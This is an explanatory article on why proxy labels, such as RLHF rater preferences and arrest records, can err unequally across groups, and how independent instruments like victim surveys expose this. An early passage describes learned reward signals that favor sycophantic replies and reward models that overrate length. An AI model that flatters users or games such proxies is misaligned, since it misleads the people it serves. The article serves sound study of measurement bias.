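# Auditing proxy reward signals against independent measurements

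## Why can a proxy's errors not be read off the data it produces?

Developers of AI systems often want a model to have a quality that nobody can record directly, such as helpfulness to its users, so they train it on something related that can be recorded, such as a rater's verdict on its answers. Other fields make similar substitutions. A hospital that wants to know its patients' medical needs has records of what their care cost. A court that wants to know whether released defendants commit further crimes has records of whether the police arrested them again. The quantity of interest is the *target*, and the recorded quantity that stands in for it is the *proxy*. An *instrument* is any procedure that measures the target, with errors of its own. Arrest records and surveys of crime victims are both instruments for measuring crime.

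A proxy is often good enough for comparing groups if it errs to the same degree for all of them, but not if it errs more for some than for others. These two kinds of proxy can produce exactly the same data.

### Arrests and raters' choices

Courts in the United States use statistical tools to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Developers cannot observe offending directly, so they fit and test these tools on arrests or convictions. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that an arrest depends on how the police work as well as on what the person did. Police also sometimes arrest innocent people.

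In AI, the counterpart is a paid rater who reads two chatbot replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The target is how helpful each reply was, and the proxy is the rater's pick. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such choices, in which the question was who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's reply. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which may have been accuracy, length or the polite caveat.

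Developers turn many thousands of such choices into a *reward signal*, the score or label that training pushes a model to increase. They first fit a *reward model*, usually a pretrained language model whose last layer they replace with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for reply y to prompt x. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

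P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two replies have the same score, the reward model predicts that raters are equally likely to pick either, and if the scores differ by 1, it predicts that they will pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores carry information, because adding the same number to every score leaves these predictions unchanged. Fitting adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the chatbot toward replies with high scores, with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behavior. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains the chatbot on a prediction of what raters would pick and never measures helpfulness itself.

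*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contrasts learned rewards with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its unit tests. If a checkable reward favors wrong answers, someone specified the checker badly. But a learned reward can favor replies that agree with the user even when the reward model fits its labels perfectly, because raters who like agreement produce labels that favor it.

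### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Raters misclick, misread and get bored. If the resulting errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, they average out in a large dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that errors do not average out when some influence pushes many judgments in the same direction, even if every rater works alone. Their paper proposes a hypothesis about raters working under strain and has no data of its own, but the statistical point is general.

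*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of proxy labels in decision-making software, distinguishes uniform error, which is random noise, from class-dependent error, where a recorder gets positive and negative cases wrong at different rates. Police who miss 40% of offenses and never arrest an innocent person make class-dependent errors. Their record understates crime, but if they miss 40% in every neighborhood, the ratio of recorded crime between two neighborhoods is still right. *Group-dependent error*, whose rate or direction differs between groups, makes the ratio wrong too.

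"Group" can mean several things in this setting, including the people whom a system serves or judges. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test in which a reward model scored an identical reply under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Scores were higher under the white and male prompts, by a constant of about 0.24 on the model's own scale. This constant cancels when the training algorithm compares only replies to the same prompt, just as it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers also found a bonus for replies tailored to the version of the prompt they answered, and this bonus does not cancel.

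The group may instead be the people doing the rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review work by Sap and colleagues, who showed that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label toxic, and by Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models align more closely with Western, white, college-educated and younger people than with others. In crime data, the equivalent people are the officers who decide whether to make an arrest and the victims who decide whether to call the police.

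Finally, the group may be a kind of text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models often give long replies high scores regardless of how helpful they are, and may also give higher scores to replies with exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Similarly, the share of crimes that police learn about varies by type of crime. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, victims said that the police had learned of 73% of robberies but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults.

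These meanings overlap in practice. If one population of users tends to write short questions and get short answers, a reward model that overrates length will underrate the answers those users get, even if the prompts contain no demographic cues. But the remedies differ. For example, recruiting a broader pool of raters may not correct the overrating of length if all of them like long replies.

### One record, many possible truths

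Two numbers describe how an instrument errs on yes-or-no cases. Suppose that raters mark each reply as acceptable or bad. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly bad replies that they mark bad, and *specificity* is the share of truly acceptable replies that they mark acceptable. For arrests, sensitivity is the share of offenders whom the police arrest and specificity the share of non-offenders whom they leave alone. Each group has its own pair of values. (For pairwise choices the matching quantity is how often the rater picks the truly better reply, and it too can differ by group.)

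Write π for the true rate of bad cases in a group, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The recorded rate is then

recorded rate = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp).

The first term counts bad cases that the recorder caught, and the second counts false alarms. An analyst who has only the record knows the left-hand side, which is one number per group, but the right-hand side has three unknowns per group.

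Even without false alarms (Sp = 1), different combinations of true rates and detection rates can produce the same recorded rates. Suppose that 20% of cases are bad in both group A and group B, and that the recorder catches 60% of them in A and 40% in B. The recorded rates are then 12% and 8%. They would also be 12% and 8% if the recorder caught 60% of bad cases in both groups but the true rates were 20% in A and 13.3% in B.

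| | True rate, A | Sensitivity, A | Recorded, A | True rate, B | Sensitivity, B | Recorded, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal detection | 20% | 60% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Equal detection | 20% | 60% | 12% | 13.3% | 60% | 8% |

Taken at face value, the record implies that bad cases are a third rarer in B. That is correct if detection is equal, but in the unequal-detection scenario the two groups have the same true rate. The record is also consistent with true rates of 13.3% in both groups and sensitivities of 90% in A and 60% in B. If there are no false alarms, the true rate in B could be anything from 8%, if the recorder misses nothing, to 100%, if it misses 92% of cases. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The data do not determine the quantity of interest, so no calculation on the data alone can recover it.

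Collecting more data does not help. The recorded 8% for group B has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 0.05 with a million, but both rows of the table still fit the more precise rate. Breaking the record down by age or neighborhood does not help either, because every subgroup adds its own set of unknowns along with one recorded rate.

Testing a model on data held out from training, a standard check in machine learning, does not expose the proxy's errors, because the held-out labels come from the same recorder. Guerdan and colleagues separate the measurement step, where someone decides that the proxy will stand for the target, from the prediction step, where a model learns to predict the proxy. Held-out data test only the prediction step. They also describe the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines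 a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. In the example above, such a model flags 12% of A and 8% of B and scores 100% on held-out records. Under unequal detection, it also misses 120 of every 200 bad cases in group B, against 80 of every 200 in group A.

Fairness checks have the same problem, because most of them compare error rates between groups, and they count errors against the recorded label. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) states that label error in the test data makes a fairness audit's results unreliable. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues warn that a risk tool can look fair as a predictor of re-arrest but be unfair, by the same measure, as a predictor of re-offense.

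In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS, a risk tool used in Broward County, Florida, wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, counting re-arrest as the outcome. A reanalysis by Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova undercuts one popular reply, that the gap was a by-product of different re-arrest rates and would tend to disappear in groups with equal rates. They supposed that true reoffense rates were equal, which meant that another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without an arrest. They did not know which ones, so they tried every split of these hidden reoffenders between high and low risk scores. For most splits, the disparities were even larger than in the arrest data. The reanalysis does not establish that COMPAS is worse than ProPublica thought, because it assumes no false arrests and a complete record for Black defendants, which the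 researchers call implausible simplifications.

Correcting for measurement error can also make a problem look smaller. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, studied a healthcare decision problem where the standard checks had found unfairness. The unfairness disappeared once they modeled the measurement error. So an auditor cannot assume that the truth is generally worse, or generally better, than the record.

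### Measuring the same thing another way

Criminologists have faced this problem for about a century and have responded by finding more ways to measure crime. Thornberry and Krohn (2003), in *Comparison of Self-Report and Official Data for Measuring Crime*, identify three basic ways to do so on a large scale. Official records, the oldest, cover what police and courts noticed and recorded. *Victimization surveys* ask people what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they reported them to the police; the main American one is the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS). *Self-report surveys* ask people what offenses they have committed. Studies in the 1940s found that surprisingly many respondents admitted to offenses, although many researchers had doubted that anyone would answer.

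The case for going beyond records predates the surveys. In 1931 the criminologist Thorsten Sellin, whom Thornberry and Krohn quote, observed that a crime rate loses value as an index "as the distance from the crime itself in terms of procedure increases". Court statistics are worse than police statistics, and prison statistics are worse still, because at each step somebody decides whether the case continues, and that decision may depend on more than the crime. The score that trains a chatbot is similarly removed from whether a reply helped the user. A rater, usually someone other than the user, forms an impression of the reply and records it with a click, and the score is a reward model's prediction of that click.

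A victim survey is closer to the crime than police records are, but it can also be wrong. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) reports that the NCVS found 8.9 violent victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older in 2024, excluding simple assault. Victims said 5.3 of these had come to police attention, while police records gave 3.7 per 1,000 residents. But the survey leaves out homicide, young children, homeless people and people in institutions, so part of the gap is a difference in coverage. The survey's estimates also depend on its questionnaire. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, also fielded a redesigned version in 2024. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives a 2024 property crime rate of 138.0 per 1,000 households from the redesigned version and 97.6 from the old one. Vandalism,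 which the old total leaves out, accounts for only 10.4 of the difference. The bureau warns against comparing the two versions.

Comparing flawed instruments is useful because their errors can have different causes. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, stress the importance of considering both police records and the victim survey when judging changes in crime, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend "converging sources of evidence" for proxy labels generally. This practice is usually called triangulation, and the numbers from the table can illustrate it. Suppose we add a survey that catches half of all bad cases in both groups, which makes it a poorer instrument than the recorder in group A. If the recorder's detection is unequal across the groups, the survey finds 10% in A and 10% in B. If it is equal, the survey finds 10% in A and 6.7% in B. The survey results can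 therefore distinguish between two explanations that no quantity of records could separate.

This relies on an assumption about the survey that could be wrong. If the survey finds 10% in both groups, someone can still believe that the true rates are 20% and 13.3%, but only by also believing that the survey catches 50% of cases in A and 75% in B, and they should be able to explain that difference. The survey is a weaker check on the police record when both fail for the same reason. If people in group B distrust officials, they may avoid both the police and a government interviewer. Even if the true rate were 20% in both groups, a survey that caught 50% of cases in A and 33% in B would find 10% and 6.7%, and would seem to confirm the police record.

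## What do victim and drug-use surveys show about arrest data?

Since the 1970s, criminologists have used victim surveys to check whether American arrest records err more for some racial groups than for others. Most victims of a robbery or an assault saw the offender, so the National Crime Victimization Survey (formerly the National Crime Survey) asks them how many offenders there were and their apparent sex, age and race. Their answers cover many offenders whom the police never identified. Drug offenses have no victim to interview, so researchers compare drug arrests with surveys of drug use instead. Arrest records agree fairly well with the victim surveys but poorly with the drug-use surveys.

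### Following the shares from offense to arrest

For violent crime, researchers compare each group's share of three totals: all offenders described by victims, offenders in the incidents that victims said came to police attention, and arrests. If a group's share is higher among incidents known to the police than among all incidents, the police hear about its offenses more often than about other people's. If its share is higher among arrests than among known incidents, the police make more arrests per known offense in that group than in others.

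The size of a change has an exact meaning. Take a group's odds, which are its share divided by everyone else's share. If a fraction s of the group's offenses gets through a step, and a fraction t of everyone else's, then

odds after = odds before × (s / t).

Suppose a group makes up 40% of the offenders in incidents known to the police and 50% of arrestees. Its odds rise from 0.67 among offenders to 1 among arrestees, so s/t, the ratio of the two sensitivities, is 1.5. An offense by a member of this group is therefore 1.5 times as likely to end in an arrest as an offense by anyone else. The sensitivities themselves remain unknown, because missing the same fraction of offenses in every group does not change the shares. The formula also assumes that the police arrest only people who committed the offense.

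The method works only when victims saw the offender. In the 1982 survey, 794 of 862 robbery victims could describe their assailants' age, race and number, but only 33 of 960 auto theft victims could (Langan 1985, *Racism on Trial*). Most comparisons therefore cover rape, robbery and assault.

### Hindelang's comparison and its successors

The best-known comparison is by Hindelang (1978). At the time, studies of official data generally attributed the high Black share of arrests to greater involvement in crime, while self-report studies generally attributed it to selection by the justice system. Hindelang added a third measurement, comparing victims' reports from the 1974 national surveys of households and businesses with the FBI's arrest figures for the same year for rape, robbery, aggravated assault and simple assault. According to Langan, Hindelang reasoned that victims' reports measure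 involvement and arrests measure involvement plus selection bias, so the difference between them measures the bias.

For robbery, the Black share was 62% in both arrests and victims' accounts, according to Sampson and Lauritsen (1997), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Crime and Criminal Justice*. For the other three offenses, the Black share was slightly higher in arrests than in victims' accounts. Hindelang concluded that selection accounted for some of the disproportion in arrests for those offenses, and greater involvement for most of it.

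The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, made a similar comparison for 1986 to 1990. Per capita, police arrested Black people for robbery at 12 to 14 times the white rate. This disparity nearly disappeared when GAO (1994) compared arrests with the number of offenders in incidents that victims had reported to the police. In 1988, for example, the Black rate was about 13 times the white rate both for robbery arrests and for robbers whom victims described. Some disparity remained for simple assault. In 1987, 1988 and 1989, police made 1.4 to 1.7 times as many arrests for every Black offender victims described as for every white one.

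The survey and arrest figures for robbery agreed slightly less closely in 1992. Sampson and Lauritsen put the Black share for that year at 56% in the survey and 61% in arrests, but they caution against reading this as growing bias. The survey figures covered only incidents with a single offender, whereas the arrest figures included people who had offended in groups, so a rise in group robberies by Black offenders could create a gap without any change in policing.

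These comparisons also don't rule out bias by victims, who might be more likely to call the police about a Black offender. Langan checked for this in ten years of data on seven crimes. The Black share of offenders was higher in reported incidents than in all incidents in 33 of 70 comparisons, close to the 35 expected by chance. This is some evidence against such bias, but the count ignores the size of each difference, and for burglary, larceny and auto theft it relies on the few victims who saw an offender.

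### The 2018 figures

In January 2021, the Bureau of Justice Statistics published a newer version of the comparison, *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021). It counts every offender in group incidents, which removes the mismatch in the 1992 figures. This matters because Black people made up 22% of offenders in single-offender incidents and 43% in group incidents. The table below gives Beck's results. Serious violence means rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault, and "white" and "Black" exclude Hispanic people.

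| | US residents | Offenders, all incidents | Offenders, incidents reported to police | Arrestees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All nonfatal violence** | | | | |
| Black | 12.5% | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| White | 60.4% | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 14.2% | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| **Serious nonfatal violence** | | | | |
| Black | 12.5% | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |
| White | 60.4% | 43.8% | 40.9% | 38.7% |
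| Hispanic | 18.3% | 15.5% | 12.0% | 21.4% |

Black people made up 12.5% of residents but 28.9% of the offenders whom victims described. This is by far the largest change in their share, and it comes before the police are involved. The share rises to 34.9% in incidents reported to the police, which by the odds formula means that offenses by Black people reached the police about 1.3 times as often as other offenses. The share then falls to 33.0% among arrests, or about 0.9 times as many arrests per known offense as for other people. So if the record of violent arrests overstates Black involvement in 2018, the estimates suggest that the cause is which crimes people report rather than whom the police arrest afterwards. But the survey shares have standard errors of 2.6 and 4.0 points, so the six-point rise may be partly or wholly noise.

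Beck tested each survey share against the arrest share. For Black people none of the differences was statistically significant, and Beck states in the brief that police arrested white and Black people in proportion to their involvement in serious violence. The test does not establish this. The largest difference was for reported serious incidents, where Black people made up 42.8% of offenders and 36.1% of arrestees. The survey figure has a standard error of 5.9 points, because few of the people interviewed had suffered serious violence, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 54%. If the true share were 31%, police would be arresting Black offenders about 1.25 times as often per known offense as everyone else. If it were 54%, they would be arresting them about half as often. The test would not detect either of these large disparities. To show that two shares are nearly equal,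 a researcher has to choose a tolerable difference and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

Hispanic people were 12.6% of offenders in reported incidents but 17.6% of arrestees, and for serious violence the figures were 12.0% and 21.4%. These differences are significant, but missing survey answers may explain part of them. Victims could not tell whether the offender was Hispanic in 9% of single-offender incidents and 12% of those with multiple offenders, and Beck left out incidents where the victim did not report the offender's race or ethnicity. If a tenth of all offenders in reported serious incidents had an unknown ethnicity and every one of them were Hispanic, the Hispanic share would rise only to 20.8%, so missing answers are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

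Misperception could explain more of the gap. When victims mistake Hispanic offenders for non-Hispanic white ones, the Hispanic share in the survey falls and the white share rises. Together, the two groups make up 60.9% of offenders in reported incidents and 63.5% of arrestees, a much smaller difference than for Hispanic people alone. The arrest shares are also estimates, because police agencies reported race and ethnicity separately and Beck combined them using 2016 records from agencies that covered about 31% of the population. The survey therefore gives a reason to look for excess arrests of Hispanic people but cannot establish whether they occurred.

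Totals for all violence can also hide differences between offenses. The table below shows the Black share for each offense in 2018, with the arrest column calculated from Beck's arrest counts.

| | Share of offenders in survey (95% interval) | Share of arrestees |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 51.1% (43.3–58.9) | 53.3% |
| Aggravated assault | 33.9% (21.0–46.8) | 32.8% |
| Rape | 22.1% (14.5–29.7) | 28.0% |
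| Simple assault | 23.3% (18.6–28.0) | 31.4% |

Arrest data and victim survey data match closely for robbery and aggravated assault but not for simple assault, where the odds ratio of about 1.5 falls in the range that GAO found three decades earlier. Some of that difference could be an artifact, because the arrest category, "other assault", includes stalking, intimidation and hazing, which the survey does not measure, and the survey column includes incidents that nobody reported to police. But Hindelang's 1974 data also showed a surplus of Black arrestees for minor assaults, which makes the difference harder to dismiss. Arrests for "other assault" make up two-thirds of all arrests in the 2018 comparison.

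### Two readings of the match

Hindelang and Langan interpreted the match between victim surveys and arrest data to mean that Black people are overrepresented in arrests for violent crime mainly because they commit a disproportionate share of it. Homicide data, which depend on neither arrests nor interviews, support this interpretation. Sampson and Lauritsen report from death certificates that the age-adjusted homicide death rate in 1992 was 6.5 times as high for the Black population as for the white population, and violent crime occurs disproportionately between people of the same race. This interpretation does not explain why offending rates differ. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) describes racial differences in both victimization and serious offending, and connects them closely to structural racism.

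The match could also arise from biases that cancel out. Suppose that 100 people in group A and 100 in group B each commit one robbery. The police arrest 40 robbers from A, and 30 robbers and 10 innocent people from B. Each group makes up half of the offenders and half of the arrestees, so the comparison shows no bias, even though people in B suffer more false arrests and B's robbers more often go free. Blumstein (1982), in *On the Racial Disproportionality of United States' Prison Populations*, warns of such cancellation in the courts and cites a study of rape cases in one city. Black defendants there received harsher treatment when the victim was of another race and more lenient treatment when the victim was Black, and the net effect on Black defendants was close to zero.

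Comparing arrest data with victim surveys may miss other biases that both share. Victims may misjudge an offender's race, and the police usually start from the victim's description. Sampson and Lauritsen report that Hindelang compared rape victims' survey answers with police reports and found that the two agreed on race in over 96% of cases. They add that this is not definitive, since an arrest based on a victim's description will tend to match it. Beck notes that victims may also learn an offender's ethnicity from police reports or arrest records, which could then influence their survey answers. McNeely and Pope (1981), in *Socioeconomic and Racial Issues in the Measurement of Criminal Involvement*, argue that arrests, victim reports and self-reports all have biases that make any conclusion about race and crime questionable.

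That goes too far for robbery. A large hidden bias would require several kinds of error to have offset one another to about the same degree in 1974, the late 1980s and 2018. The simpler explanation is that each group's share of robbery arrests roughly matches its share of robberies. But this applies to national totals, while a risk tool scores individuals. The totals can match even if police arrest the wrong people, as groups A and B illustrate. They also count offenses rather than offenders, so one prolific robber can appear in many victims' reports.

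National totals may also hide local mismatches between arrests and victim reports. *Estimating Race-Specific Offending Rates* (Messner and South, 1988) compared the two sources for robbery and assault in 25 cities. They agreed more closely on which cities had high rates of offending by Black people than on which had high rates of offending by white people, especially for robbery. So arrests can be a better guide to one group's offending than to another's, even where the national shares match.

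### Offenses without a victim

Buying or smoking marijuana has no victim who could call the police or describe the offender to a survey interviewer. GAO left drug trafficking out of its comparison because there were no data on the race of the people involved. Researchers can measure drug use with the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks people about their own behavior.

Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, combined that survey with police records for 2017 to 2019. They calculated an enforcement rate by dividing the number of incidents that police recorded for using, buying or possessing marijuana by the amount of illegal activity, which in their main model is the number of days on which people used the drug. They estimated days of use by multiplying the average use reported by survey respondents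 of each race, sex, age band and poverty status by the number of such people in each county. The enforcement ratio is the Black enforcement rate divided by the white one, and it equals 1 if police record the same number of incidents per day of use in both groups.

The ratio was above 2 in 1,494 of 2,083 counties (about 70%) and above 5 in 734. Sampling error explains only some of this, since the whole 95% confidence interval was above 2 in 1,118 counties. The ratio was below 0.8 in 38 counties.

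When Butcher and colleagues used days on which people bought marijuana in public as the base, instead of days of use, however, the number of counties with a ratio above 2 fell to 574, and the number below 0.8 rose to 372. Black users reported buying more often and more visibly. Among men aged 18 to 25 above the poverty line, Black users bought on 10 days a month and white users on 7, and 35% of the Black users had made their last purchase in public, compared with 20% of the white users. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* gives a similar picture using arrests reported by users instead of police records. Black people are 13% of past-year users and report 23% of the users' drug arrests, but they also report 24% of the purchases.

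The two bases suit different purposes. A researcher testing whether police treat similar conduct alike has reason to compare people who buy drugs in similar places, and on that basis much of the disparity may come from where people buy. But for arrests to work as a proxy for drug offending, an arrest must represent the same amount of offending in each group. If police mostly catch people who buy on the street, and one group buys there more often, the proxy overstates that group's drug use even if every officer is impartial. Butcher and colleagues conclude that enforcement focuses, at a minimum, on activities that are more visible rather than more illegal.

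Butcher and colleagues' county figures have weaknesses. The survey does not give respondents' locations, so the researchers had to assume that demographically similar people use marijuana equally often in every county of the same type, urban or rural. Police records also count many Hispanic people as white, which may make the ratio too low. Black respondents may understate their drug use more than white respondents do, which would make it too high. But correcting for this would bring a ratio of 2 down to 1 only if Black respondents reported half as large a share of their drug use as white respondents did, and the researchers judge the likely underreporting too small to explain the disparities.

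*Racial Disparities in Arrests for Drug Violations in the US*, by Butcher, Zilka and Weller, also covers heroin, crack, powder cocaine and methamphetamine. It reports that racial differences in self-reported use do not explain the differences in recorded incidents, although the disparities shrink when measured against admissions to drug treatment instead. It estimates that police record one marijuana incident for about every 12,000 days of use. By contrast, police learn of most robberies. When nearly every offense goes unrecorded, small differences in where people carry or buy drugs, or in how often police search them, can produce large differences in the record.

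The error can also change over time. Sampson and Lauritsen report that Black people were about twice as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offenses from 1965 until the early 1980s, and more than five times as likely by the end of the 1980s. Surveys showed drug use falling in both groups while arrests grew, and Sampson and Lauritsen attribute the change to the government's targeting of particular drugs and kinds of trafficking. An audit of drug arrests from 1980 would have been a poor guide to the bias in 1989.

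An arrest record can therefore be close to unbiased for robbery and badly biased for drug use, even when the same police department produces both. One plausible reason is that officers have more discretion over drug arrests. Police usually learn of a robbery from a victim who can describe the offender, while they find most drug offenses by choosing where to patrol and whom to search. Blumstein found a similar pattern after arrest when he compared the racial makeup of people arrested in 1978 with that of state prisoners in 1979. The share of the racial disproportion in imprisonment that differences in arrests did not explain was 2.8% for homicide, 15.6% for robbery, 33.1% for burglary and 48.9% for drug offenses. This share was generally larger where officials had more discretion.

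Many risk tools are nevertheless trained on a single label, such as re-arrest for any offense. How much that label's error differs between groups depends on the mix of offenses that lead to arrest, so a tool's bias can change when police priorities do, even if nobody's behavior changes. Butcher and colleagues recommend that developers at least check how their results change when they remove drug offenses from the training data.

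## How did criminologists test the surveys themselves?

Victim surveys and arrest records broadly agree about robbery, but self-report surveys, the third source, long contradicted both. When researchers in the 1950s and 1960s asked teenagers which offenses they had committed, the answers differed little by race or family income. According to Weis, in *Issues in the Measurement of Criminal Careers*, such surveys implied that Black youths were less than 1.1 times as likely as white youths to offend. The ratios from official records were so much higher that the two ranges did not overlap.

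The disagreement alone could not show whether the records or the surveys were at fault, so criminologists began to test the surveys too.

### Asking about the same offenses

The early self-report surveys mostly left out the offenses that lead to arrest. An influential 1957 questionnaire by Short and Nye listed 21 acts, but most of their analysis used only seven, nearly all minor. Thornberry and Krohn describe how Hindelang, Hirschi and Weis compared offenders' characteristics in self-reports, victims' accounts and arrest data in 1979. The victims' accounts and arrest data resembled each other more than either resembled the self-reports. The three researchers argued that this was to be expected, since victim surveys and arrest data both cover serious crimes that the self-report surveys did not ask about. Results from a survey about truancy and petty theft can therefore differ from robbery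 arrest data even if every respondent answers truthfully.

The answer categories caused another problem. *The Self-Report Method for Measuring Delinquency and Crime*, an earlier review by Thornberry and Krohn, points out that Short and Nye's highest category was "often", so a teenager who stole 50 times could give the same answer as one who stole five times. Suppose that 10 of every 100 teenagers in each of two groups steal. In group A all ten steal five times a year, while in group B five steal five times and five steal 50 times. The survey would show no difference between the groups, although group B commits 275 thefts to group A's 50. Police records count incidents, so they would show a large difference.

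In 1980, Elliott and Ageton published results from the National Youth Survey of 1,725 Americans aged 11 to 17. Interviewers asked about serious offenses and let respondents report however many they had committed. A small minority of youths committed a disproportionate share of these offenses. When their full counts were included, the links between serious offending and both race and class came closer to those in official data.

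Respondents also report acts that no officer would pursue. When interviewers asked for details, some reported thefts turned out to be pranks, such as hiding a classmate's books, and some reported serious assaults were siblings roughhousing. Huizinga and Elliott (1986), in *Reassessing the Reliability and Validity of Self-Report Delinquency Measures*, estimate that 36% of the answers in the National Youth Survey described something too trivial for a charge or belonged under a different question. But they found no consistent difference in such answers by race, sex or class. Trivial answers therefore inflated the total but did little to distort comparisons between groups.

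These adjustments, which align what the two instruments measure, resolved only part of the puzzle. Two research teams recommended nearly the same adjustments but reached different answers about class. Hindelang, Hirschi and Weis surveyed teenagers in Seattle about 69 acts and found almost no link between class and offending in either the survey or the official data, with correlations from −0.01 to −0.08. Much of the earlier evidence for a strong link in official data had come from comparing neighborhoods, which tends to exaggerate the link for individuals. Elliott and Ageton found a moderate link between class and serious offending in their national sample.

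The Seattle sources still disagreed on race. Official records showed about twice as many offenders per capita among Black youths as among white youths, whereas the self-reports showed a ratio near one. For some violent acts, such as robbery, the share of youths who reported ever committing them was nearly twice as high among Black youths. But on five of the six scales that counted how often respondents had offended, white youths reported more offending than Black youths did. The choice of questions could no longer easily explain the disagreement, so the answers, the records or both might be inaccurate.

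### Asking the same people twice

Researchers can test the answers simply by repeating the interview a few weeks later and checking whether the answers change. The usual measure, test-retest reliability, is the correlation between the two sets of scores. In Seattle most of these correlations were above 0.9, but the two rounds were only 45 minutes apart, so respondents could remember what they had said. In the National Youth Survey, researchers interviewed 177 respondents again after about four weeks, and the correlations averaged 0.74.

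These coefficients are hard to compare between groups, because reliability measures error relative to how much people differ:

reliability = (variance of scores − variance of errors) / variance of scores.

Huizinga and Elliott give an example in which every score is off by one, up or down, so that the error variance is 1. Reliability is then 0.5 if the scores have a variance of 2, and 0.9 if they have a variance of 10. A group whose members differ little will therefore seem to give less reliable answers even if its errors are no larger. The survey's results show how misleading the coefficient can be. For the most serious offenses the correlation was only 0.65, yet 97% of respondents changed their count by two or less. For delinquency in general the correlation was 0.75, but only 38% changed their count by so little.

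The evidence on race was mixed here too. In Seattle, reliability ranged from 0.62 to 0.81 for Black males with a police record and from 0.84 to 0.97 for everyone else. Huizinga and Elliott found no consistent racial difference in the national survey, but they did find that errors grew with the number of offenses. When asked again, about 60% of respondents who had reported five or fewer offenses gave a total within two of their first answer, compared with about 20% of those who had reported more. Frequent offenders can give only a rough count, so if one group contains more of them, its answers will contain larger errors even if both groups are equally honest.

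Repeating the question also cannot expose a lie that the respondent tells twice. For that, researchers need some other evidence about the same person.

### Comparing answers with police records

Steinberg, Schubert and colleagues (2004), who studied serious adolescent offenders in Phoenix and Philadelphia, argue that researchers should apply several methods to the same population where they can, because every method of studying crime has important limitations. One way to do this is a *record check*, in which researchers check whether each respondent's survey answers include the offenses in their official record.

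The Seattle study was designed to test the surveys. Its researchers sampled teenagers with no record, with a police record and with a court record, and divided each group by sex and race. The people who gave out the questionnaires did not know which respondents had records, and the respondents did not know that they had been chosen partly on that basis. The researchers then correlated the number of different types of offense each teenager admitted with his or her official record. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.65 for white males, white females and Black females, but only 0.35 for Black males. These figures suggest *differential validity*, which means that an instrument tracks its target better in one group than in another, but they compare the survey with official records rather than with offending itself.

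Staff of the National Youth Survey ran a similar check on a national sample, searching police files within ten miles of each respondent's home. The wide search proved necessary because nearly half of the arrests were outside the home jurisdiction. Because a youth may report a gang fight that the police filed as disturbing the peace, Huizinga and Elliott scored each arrest under two definitions of a match. A tight match required the youth to report essentially the offense in the file, while a broad match accepted any reported offense that could conceivably have led to the arrest.

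| | White males | Black males |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle: recorded offenses that respondents reported | 90% | 67% |
| Seattle: serious recorded offenses that respondents reported | 80% | 43% |
| National survey: arrests with a tight match | 76% | 40% |
| National survey: arrests with a broad match | 84% | 61% |

The broad rule shrinks the racial gap in the national survey from 36 percentage points to 23. Some of the apparent concealment was therefore a difference in how youths and police described the same event. Only 18 Black males in the survey had an arrest record, with 57 arrests among them, so a few unusually secretive or forgetful respondents could account for much of the remaining gap.

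Later studies make a general racial difference in the accuracy of survey answers look less likely. Farrington and colleagues (1996), whose work Thornberry and Krohn review, compared boys' answers in Pittsburgh with juvenile court petitions. Boys who reported serious delinquency had about three times the odds of a petition. The answers predicted later petitions about equally well for Black and white boys. For existing petitions, white boys' answers about their offenses agreed better with court records, but Black boys were more likely to admit being caught by the police.

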